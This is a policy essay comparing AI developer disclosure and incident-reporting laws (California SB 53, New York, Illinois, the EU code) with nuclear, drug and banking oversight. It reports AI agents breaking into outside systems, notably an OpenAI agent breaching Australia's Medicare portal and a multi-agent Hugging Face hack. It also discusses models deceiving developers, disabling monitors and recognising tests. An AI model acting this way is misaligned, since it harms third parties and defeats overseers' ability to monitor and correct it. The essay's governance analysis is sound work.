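Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

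- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

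If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

A company may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. European drug rules don't provide for redaction on public-safety grounds. But the European Medicines Agency approves redactions before publication, whereas no official has to approve an AI company's.

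SB 53 also protects employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but an engineer outside the safety team who saw something dangerous but legal would have weaker protection. This limit is serious because employees have often exposed corporate fraud.

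The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

### New York and Illinois

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws and argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. Their changes mostly concern timing, money and checking.

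Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second trigger, a company could delay its report by delaying its determination, as listed companies can with a cyberattack.

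If a developer learns enough about an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 to trigger New York's reporting duty, it must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. If it also counts as having discovered the incident that Monday, it must report to California by 16 March.

New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can write rules requiring more information, for example after an incident. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement listing its contacts and, if it is privately held, every owner of at least 5%. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

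Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its new law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. These rules avoid part of the problem with credit ratings, although the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

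The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy. The audit covers whether the developer met the Act's requirements, including following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

The audit and framework duties begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while the whistleblower protections and the duty to file an ownership statement begin in 2027. The Act gives no later date for its 72-hour incident reports, so those should also begin in 2027.

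Lawyers disagree about whether these laws amount to one standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonized and in effect a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first description fits the published documents better, because a developer can probably write one framework for all three states. But the developer would have to report an incident to at least three state offices, with different deadlines.

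### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has the wider reach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

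A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time it releases a model in Europe, a confidential model report. The report describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is the closest thing in AI to a nuclear operator's safety analysis report, except that the developer does not need a licence before release. Signatories publish at most a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

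The code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm and run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer has 2 days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

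These deadlines help only if the incident counts as serious. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it leads to, so it is unclear how far the duty covers a break-in that hurts nobody. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research group LawAI, gives the example of a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a software distribution service, that OpenAI did not report. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason, and wants regulators to interpret the duty more broadly.

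| What the developer discloses | Recipient | Deadline | Public or confidential | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028) | Everyone | Yearly review; publish material changes within 30 days | Public, with redactions | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, in New York and Illinois |
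| Report on a new model (same states) | Everyone | By release | Public, with redactions | Same |
| Summary of risk from internal use (same states) | State office | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Confidential | Same |
| Critical safety incident (same states) | State office; in Illinois also the attorney general | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Confidential, with a yearly anonymous summary | Same |
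| Independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Everyone, including the state | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it | Public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Framework and model report (EU code) | AI Office | Model report by release | Confidential, sometimes with a public summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Serious incident (EU) | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code | Confidential | Same as above |

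The European fines are much larger. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million, and the Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

### Federal promises and subpoenas

On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

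The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards exist, although an auditor could spend that month learning how the company works. A bigger weakness is that the commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would risk displeasing the administration but not a fine under the Accord. The reported commitments also leave open whether anyone outside the company will be able to read the audits.

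The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices to demand internal documents that no AI law requires a company to hand over. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. But the investigation covers only particular companies, ends when the FTC decides it has finished, and gives the public no regular reports.

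A permanent federal disclosure duty exists only in a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which appeared before Illinois's law was signed. The bill would create transparency and incident-reporting duties like those of California and New York. According to LawAI, it would also authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and have the center run a system of independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft closely tracks the three state laws, but called its prospects uncertain, partly because of the dispute over whether federal law should override state law.

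The states have prepared for a federal rule. California and New York may accept federal incident reports in place of their own if the federal standard is at least as strict, though New York would still require copies. Illinois would also require equivalent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

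### Assessors inside the companies

Developers make some of their most detailed disclosures under contract. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

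In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Because OpenAI negotiates the scope of each assessment, it has more influence over its assessors than a bank has over its examiners.

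An assessor who talks to staff and watches their work can notice problems that a quarterly summary leaves out. Because METR works inside both companies, it may recognize at one a problem it has seen at the other, as a bank supervisor can when comparing several banks. But an AI company can presumably end these agreements or decline to renew them, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. The assessors also cannot order a company to do anything.

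### What Anthropic's share offering adds

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. It will take on a listed company's usual reporting duties, and investors who buy the new shares will be able to sue over material omissions from the registration statement.

This should produce more reliable information on money and legal trouble than on safety. Anthropic has said the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models, which investors need to know. A safety near miss might not be material to investors.

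The filing also disclosed who controls the company. Fortune reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The share keeps that voting power until fewer than three co-founders have been left in that company for 90 days. Public shareholders who object to something in a filing can therefore sell their shares or sue, but they cannot vote the managers out.

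### The first year under SB 53

Nobody outside the state government and the companies knows how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services keeps the reports confidential, and its first anonymized yearly summary is not due until 1 January 2027. A low count could mean that serious incidents are rare, that the law defines them narrowly, or that companies are not reporting them. The internal-use summaries are even harder to assess, because SB 53 does not require the office to publish anything about them.

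The frameworks are public but hard to compare. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, whereas OpenAI's had dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracked. The two companies also used different names and tests for their danger levels. SB 53 requires all developers it covers to use the same headings but not the same measurements, so it lacks the standardization that Fung and colleagues consider one of the main reasons for making disclosure compulsory.

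The first public dispute was over a framework's wording. In February 2026, according to Fortune, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyberattack ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. A court would have to decide who was right, but the Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published the framework and a report on the model.

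There is no public sign that the attorney general has sued any developer under SB 53. The state can collect a penalty only by suing, so probably no developer has paid one. A year is too short to conclude that the state won't enforce the law, though the FDA's failure to fine anyone over missing trial results is a bad precedent.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's 10 November report on implementing such laws, calls SB 53 a critical first step and treats it mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They say the state's early choices, such as how much detail to demand in frameworks and which incident reports to examine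 first, will shape how it manages risks for years.

The report's contributors know the subject well, but not all of them are outsiders. Since working on the report, one has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. The report's call for fuller incident reports is still persuasive, because the events of 2026 exposed the same problem.

### What developers still need not report

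Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, and that Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law did not apply because its definition covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, and property damage only if it results from a catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers and caused $10 million in losses, the incident would usually fall outside both categories.

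California treats theft the same way. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell the state until someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed. By then the theft could be months old, and the state could do little about it. The European code's five-day deadline for reporting such thefts is much more useful.

Deception by a model is the only category of reportable incident that doesn't require actual harm, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion. For example, a model might switch off a monitoring program during an ordinary coding job and then deny it. The developer has to report this only if the incident shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a company that attributes it to a clumsy attempt to finish the job can decide it doesn't. By contrast, a nuclear operator has to report an automatic shutdown whatever it thinks caused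 it.

New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition, so they will not require developers to report any of these cases, despite their shorter deadlines. New York's office might be able to require such reports, since it can add reporting requirements by rule.

California may add its own requirements. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported in September that the governor had told state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. On 18 November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Until new rules take effect, a developer that has a near miss can usually choose whether to tell the state.

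## Who can act on what AI developers disclose?

The state offices that receive American developers' reports cannot block a release, and the outsiders who understand the models best can do little more than publish what they find. Nuclear operators and drug companies report to regulators with much more power, since the NRC can shut down a reactor and the FDA can refuse to approve a drug. An AI developer that truthfully reports a danger and has followed its own safety framework has broken neither California's law nor New York's, so neither state has grounds to fine it.

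### The state offices

California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly coordinates disaster response, has about 1,900 positions and a $3 billion budget. The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget would provide only two positions and $618,000 a year for its work on SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same budget would provide three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations.

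The two full-time Californian staff together work roughly 3,600 hours a year, about as much time as the NRC now plans to spend on routine inspections of three typical nuclear plants. They also have to set up the reporting system before they can read any reports. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written before the final vote, suggested that the office's costs might reach the low millions of dollars a year.

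California's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, was due to get eight positions and $2.2 million, more than three times as much as the emergency office. More staff to read reports at the emergency office might catch false or incomplete ones, which the attorney general could then pursue. But those staff could do little about an accurate report of a dangerous model. The office's main weakness is therefore its lack of power to act, although it is also very short of time.

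New York's office, known as DIGIT, has more authority but has only just begun hiring. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office's first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. Large developers have to pay for the office, which should make it easier to add technical staff.

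DIGIT can write rules and pass incident reports to other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for not filing its ownership statement. The law firm's account doesn't mention any power to delay or stop a release. Developers don't have to show in the ownership statement that their models are safe.

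New York's attorney general, Letitia James, can sue large developers under the RAISE Act. In November she created a unit to enforce AI laws and investigate possible harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit has a leader but is still hiring. Her office also runs a portal for technology workers who know of dangerous AI development, and their reports could include information that developers leave out. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, so enforcement depends on these two small teams.

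New York's biggest weakness is a lack of time, at least in the first year. The office can ask for more information by writing a rule, but it needs staff who know what to ask for and can understand the answers.

### Disclosure without control

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that SB 53 requires developers to describe their safety work but not to prove that it prevents harm. The law does not define an adequate risk assessment or forbid a company from releasing a model that fails one. The article says SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have banned the deployment of models that failed defined safety tests. It also objects that SB 53 relies on a single attorney general, who has hundreds of other priorities.

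The article supports its case with examples from other fields, such as financial disclosure failing to prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels failing to end obesity. These examples are weak evidence, because a law can do a lot of good without solving the whole problem. For example, American shareholders seem to have gained from the 1964 disclosure rules even though fraud continued. The article's argument about control is much stronger, since anyone can confirm it by reading SB 53.

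Supporters reply that lawmakers need evidence before they can write firmer rules. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told legislators that the law would provide evidence about risks such as AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. Newsom's expert group had described the evidence for these risks as unclear but growing. Another analysis for the California Legislature quotes the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that early measures may prove unnecessary, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Disclosure is a reasonable compromise, because fairly little is lost if the risks turn out to be small.

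Anthropic gave a different reason for supporting the bill. It argued that, without a legal duty shared by all developers, competition would tempt them to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes. A law could prevent that even if few people read the reports.

Late amendments made SB 53 worse at gathering evidence. Legislators removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For some kinds of incident, they also limited reporting to cases that cause harm. That last change is hard to square with the argument for collecting evidence first, because a state would most want to study near misses, before anyone is hurt. The argument supports SB 53 over no law, but it supports a law with a broader reporting duty even more.

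### When nobody can check the answer

The critique of disclosure applies even more directly to another Californian law, AB 2013, which since the start of 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies behind laws like this.

The first is that the required information will serve the law's purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book needs to be able to search the training data for it. No current policy gives her that access. Legislators made AB 2013 less specific before passing it, replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary".

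Lawmakers also assume that someone will enforce the duty. AB 2013 names no agency to do so, and the most likely route is the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Government agencies have few AI experts, and even an expert usually can't confirm a general summary by prompting the finished model. Honest companies also risk being sued if they disclose that they used copyrighted or personal data.

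Nutrition labels show that regulators need the capacity to check disclosures as well as the expertise to understand them. When the FDA tested a random sample of foods in 1994, 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both employ many scientists and understood the labels, but they had too many to verify and later abandoned random checks.

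The third fallacy is that disclosure will change what companies do. Customers may not understand the summary, or may find that every good model relies on similar data. Among the first disclosures under AB 2013, Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Google's were brief and general. Anthropic's was more detailed, but the researchers judged none of the three specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets.

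Training data is unusually hard for outsiders to check, so these findings don't all apply to safety reports. If a model hacks another company, the victim may have records that contradict the developer's account. The quarterly summaries of internal use are more like the training-data summaries, because only the developer has seen what they describe.

### Brussels, Washington and London

Shen and colleagues recommend giving one agency clear responsibility, enough resources and penalties in proportion to the violation. The EU AI Office comes closest. It receives developers' confidential model reports, which neither American state gets, and the Commission can impose large fines.

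The office still needs people who can tell whether a developer's case for releasing a model is sound, and AI companies compete hard to hire them. The office is therefore probably weakest at understanding what developers disclose. The fines are large enough that developers have to take the office's questions seriously.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the opposite problem, because the laws now in force don't require developers to send it their reports. The draft Great American AI Act would require developers to report critical incidents to it, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The $100 million a year in the draft is about 160 times what California's governor proposed for the state's emergency office. The center's standards and guidelines would still be voluntary.

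The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also recommends that Congress increase CAISI's funding, protect it from political turnover and give it influence over other agencies. More money would help the center understand more, but its main weakness is a lack of power, as it is for Britain's AI Security Institute. None of the laws discussed here names the British institute as a recipient of disclosures, so it depends on what developers agree to show it.

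### Assessors, investors and insurers

The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI probably understand developers' systems better than any state office does. Their main weakness is that they cannot order a company to do anything.

Investors can sell their shares or refuse to provide more money, and professional investors have time to read disclosures. They are weakest at judging how a technical danger affects a company's value, and they may also ignore harm that falls on other people.

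Insurers could have more influence if developers needed their cover. To price it, they would need a grade as trusted as the ones INPO gives nuclear plants, so they too are limited most by their ability to understand what developers disclose.

### What developers publish and who uses it

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclosed a model's size or how they had tested it. This is the newest edition of the index, and it appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it mostly measures voluntary disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

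Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added new indicators and tightened the standards for some old ones. But companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

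Developers publish many test results but often too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If a model was trained on the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization rather than ability. A model trained on the prompts in a safety test might likewise look safer than it is.

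The evidence that the index has influenced companies and lawmakers is stronger than any evidence that it has influenced customers. In 2024 companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for doing so. Wan and colleagues also say that the 2023 index influenced the EU AI Act's transparency rules and a bill in Congress. They expect it to support journalists, customers and investors too, but have not shown that it does.

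The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Their customers may have demanded more information, or less famous companies may disclose more to attract buyers. Amazon's model business also focuses on business customers, yet it scored in the middle group, so the pattern is only weak evidence that customers use disclosures.

Some customers now have an official reason to read AI developers' disclosures. New York's financial regulator has told banks and insurers that they may have to update their cyber risk assessments when a powerful new model launches, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. A large bank has security experts and can often switch to another developer. Its main difficulty is understanding the disclosures, because developers define their danger levels differently and reveal too little about their tests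 to allow a fair comparison.

Journalists and researchers can make a disclosure matter by comparing it with what the company does, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's safety framework. But a watchdog's main weakness is how little power it has, since it can only publish its accusation and hope that the attorney general or the company's customers respond.

### Safety in numbers

Sending reports to several offices reduces the damage if one is understaffed or too deferential. Suppose three offices each have a 40% chance of noticing a warning in a developer's report. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions and will receive similar reports, so they will tend to miss the same things. If the developer leaves out a crucial fact, all three may miss it.

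Recipients add more protection when they have different sources of information. No single group exposed most of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Similarly, an assessor inside an AI developer, or a company that the developer's model has hacked, could notice something missing from the developer's official report.

Each additional recipient also holds another copy that hackers could steal. Business groups warned California that its emergency office would need strong protection for developers' confidential summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would be safer than improvising a new system in each state, and it would let a small office benefit from a better-staffed one.

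The draft federal bill would instead override state laws on AI development for three years, which would probably leave CAISI as the main American recipient of incident reports. With $100 million a year, it could understand those reports far better than two people in California can. But if it overlooked a warning or came under political pressure to ignore one, no state office would have its own copy of the report.

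## Which features of the older regimes suit frontier AI, and which do not?

Rules that list the events a company must report, and examiners stationed inside the company, suit frontier AI best because legislatures could supply most of what they need. The requirement to disclose what matters to investors suits it worst. Confidential peer review, registered tests and approval before operation could all help, but in the older industries they relied on things AI mostly lacks, such as a powerful regulator or an agreed way to measure risk.

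### How AI differs from a reactor or a drug

Nuclear engineers have decades of reported faults to learn from, whereas AI developers have few serious accidents to study but a growing number of near misses. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

There is also no agreed measure of AI risk. The NRC could compare a storm in Iowa with a corroded reactor lid in Ohio because it estimated the probability of core damage for both. Nobody can make a similar comparison between a model that hacks a website and one that lies about switching off a monitor, so experts may disagree about which is worse.

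A nuclear plant can run for decades on roughly the same design, but AI developers replace their models within months, and test results for one model may not hold for the next. A reactor also produces no power until its owner has a licence, whereas AI developers use new models heavily inside the company before release and may rely on one for weeks before publishing anything about it.

Like a nuclear reactor, AI can harm people who have no dealings with its developer. A reactor's neighbours know where it is, but an AI agent can reach almost any computer on the internet. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that models often recognise that they are being tested. A truthful test report may therefore mislead.

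### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings and retrieved both public and non-public data.

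The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said there was no evidence of access to personal information, though investigations were continuing (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the portal's weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, and Albanese announced it on 24 September.

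The announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. The government then took 14 days to make the announcement.

The table applies four rules to the breach, counting from 12 August as the date of discovery. The nuclear rule is a hypothetical AI version of the NRC's, and its list of reportable events includes unauthorised access to an outside computer.

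| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Would it have required a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style trigger | The developer's national regulator | Phone call within eight hours, by 13 August at the latest; written report by 11 October | Yes |
| SEC cybersecurity rule | Investors, through a public filing | 18 August, if the company decided on 12 August that the breach was material | Almost certainly not |
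| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 27 August | Probably not |
| EU code | The EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 17 August, if the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear |

The SEC rule did not cover OpenAI, which was a private company. Even a listed developer would probably not have had to report the attack, because the rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or data, and OpenAI's agent attacked someone else's. Services Australia is a government agency, so it had no duty to file either. The breach was also unlikely to matter much to investors in a company of OpenAI's size.

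SB 53 covers an incident without actual harm only if a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied this condition to the July hack of Hugging Face and found it far from clear that the hack met every part of it. The Medicare breach fits the condition even less well, because there is no public evidence that the agent tried to hide anything from OpenAI.

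California's officials read the law narrowly too. At a hearing on 10 August, one said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That hack involved about 700 agents, so the state would be unlikely to have required a report about one agent on a statistics portal. OpenAI's regular summary of risks from internal use might have mentioned the portal breach, but SB 53 calls for summaries of risk assessments, not lists of incidents.

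The EU code is harder to apply, because a break-in that did so little harm may not count as a serious incident. The AI Act also generally covers models that a company has put on the European market. The agent was internal, so whether the Act covers it may depend on whether OpenAI had built it on a model already on that market.

None of the four rules would have required anyone to tell Australia. Nuclear power has a separate treaty for this, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires member countries to warn any country that might be affected by a radioactive release. AI has no equivalent, although Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement to protect it. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their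 borders. The Albanese government plans to introduce its own AI safety law in 2027.

### Listed triggers with short deadlines

Nuclear reporting triggers work because operators can recognise most of the listed events when they happen. An automatic reactor shutdown, for example, sets off alarms in the control room, and the operator then phones an NRC office that is always staffed.

AI developers could recognise many events too. A legislature could list as reportable any case in which a model enters a computer without permission, disables its monitoring or copies its own weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. But OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach, so a deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the longest delay. The law would also have to make developers search their agents' activity regularly. If OpenAI had been required to check each run within a week, it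 should have found the breach by 26 June.

Critics of detailed rules argue that a list will miss whatever nobody has thought of. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends that regulators begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as they learn more. That is sensible advice on how developers should make models safe, since nobody yet knows the best methods. It is less convincing for incident reports, because a broad standard, such as SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk", lets the developer decide whether its own incident counts.

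A list of reportable events can be broader than its critics expect. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report near misses, including cases in which someone used an AI system to get into a network without authorisation. That probably covers the Medicare breach, which happened two years later, though the wording fits less well because the agent acted without instructions. The proposal does not set reporting deadlines.

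A legislature could cover events that no list anticipates by adding a general duty, like the NRC's, to report anything with significant implications for public safety. It could also let an agency update the list, as Arnold and Llerena recommend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face hack, so a longer list may meet less resistance than it would have in 2025.

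Arnold and Llerena would allow more time to report many events, including ones like the Hugging Face hack, so that staff can deal with the problem first. That is reasonable for a detailed report to a regulator, but the victim needs a short warning much sooner, because somebody else can use the same weakness in the meantime. Services Australia began securing its portal only after OpenAI's email. The NRC's combination of a quick phone call and a written report within 60 days would suit AI well if the developer also had to call the victim.

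### Investor materiality

The materiality test works best when a company's own shareholders bear the risk, but most of the harm that worries AI regulators would fall on other people. For example, a developer could hack a dozen foreign agencies with little effect on its expected profits.

Supporters of extending securities disclosure, such as Strauss and colleagues, can fairly reply that investors will care about some incidents because they bring lawsuits, subpoenas and lost customers. But disclosure would then depend on whether the company expects to be caught or blamed. Outsiders most need to hear about a breach they haven't noticed, and the company may expect that breach to cost it the least.

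The NRC defines materiality by the regulator's decisions rather than investors' decisions. This definition would suit AI better because a near miss can be material even if it cost little money. An AI law could use the same wording, but it would have little effect until an agency had decisions to make about developers' models.

### Resident examiners

Close supervision is expensive, so it makes most sense when a few complicated companies can do great harm and their condition can change quickly. Frontier AI fits this description at least as well as banking does. Perhaps three to six American companies train models at the frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. If six AI developers each had a team of 20, and each person cost $300,000 a year, the 120 staff would cost $36 million a year, which the developers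 could easily pay through fees.

Supporters of "dedicated continuous supervision" emphasise examiners' right to information more than where they work. An AI supervisor would normally begin by reviewing how a developer manages risk, then investigate further if something looked wrong, for example by repeating a surprising safety test. Many British bank supervisors work away from the banks they oversee, and AI supervisors could often do the same. They would need to visit the company to study a model's inner workings, because another copy of the weights would give thieves another target.

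Continuous access would also cover models a company uses internally, which reports tied to a release can miss. In the Medicare case, an examiner could have asked in July how OpenAI checked what its research agents did on the internet.

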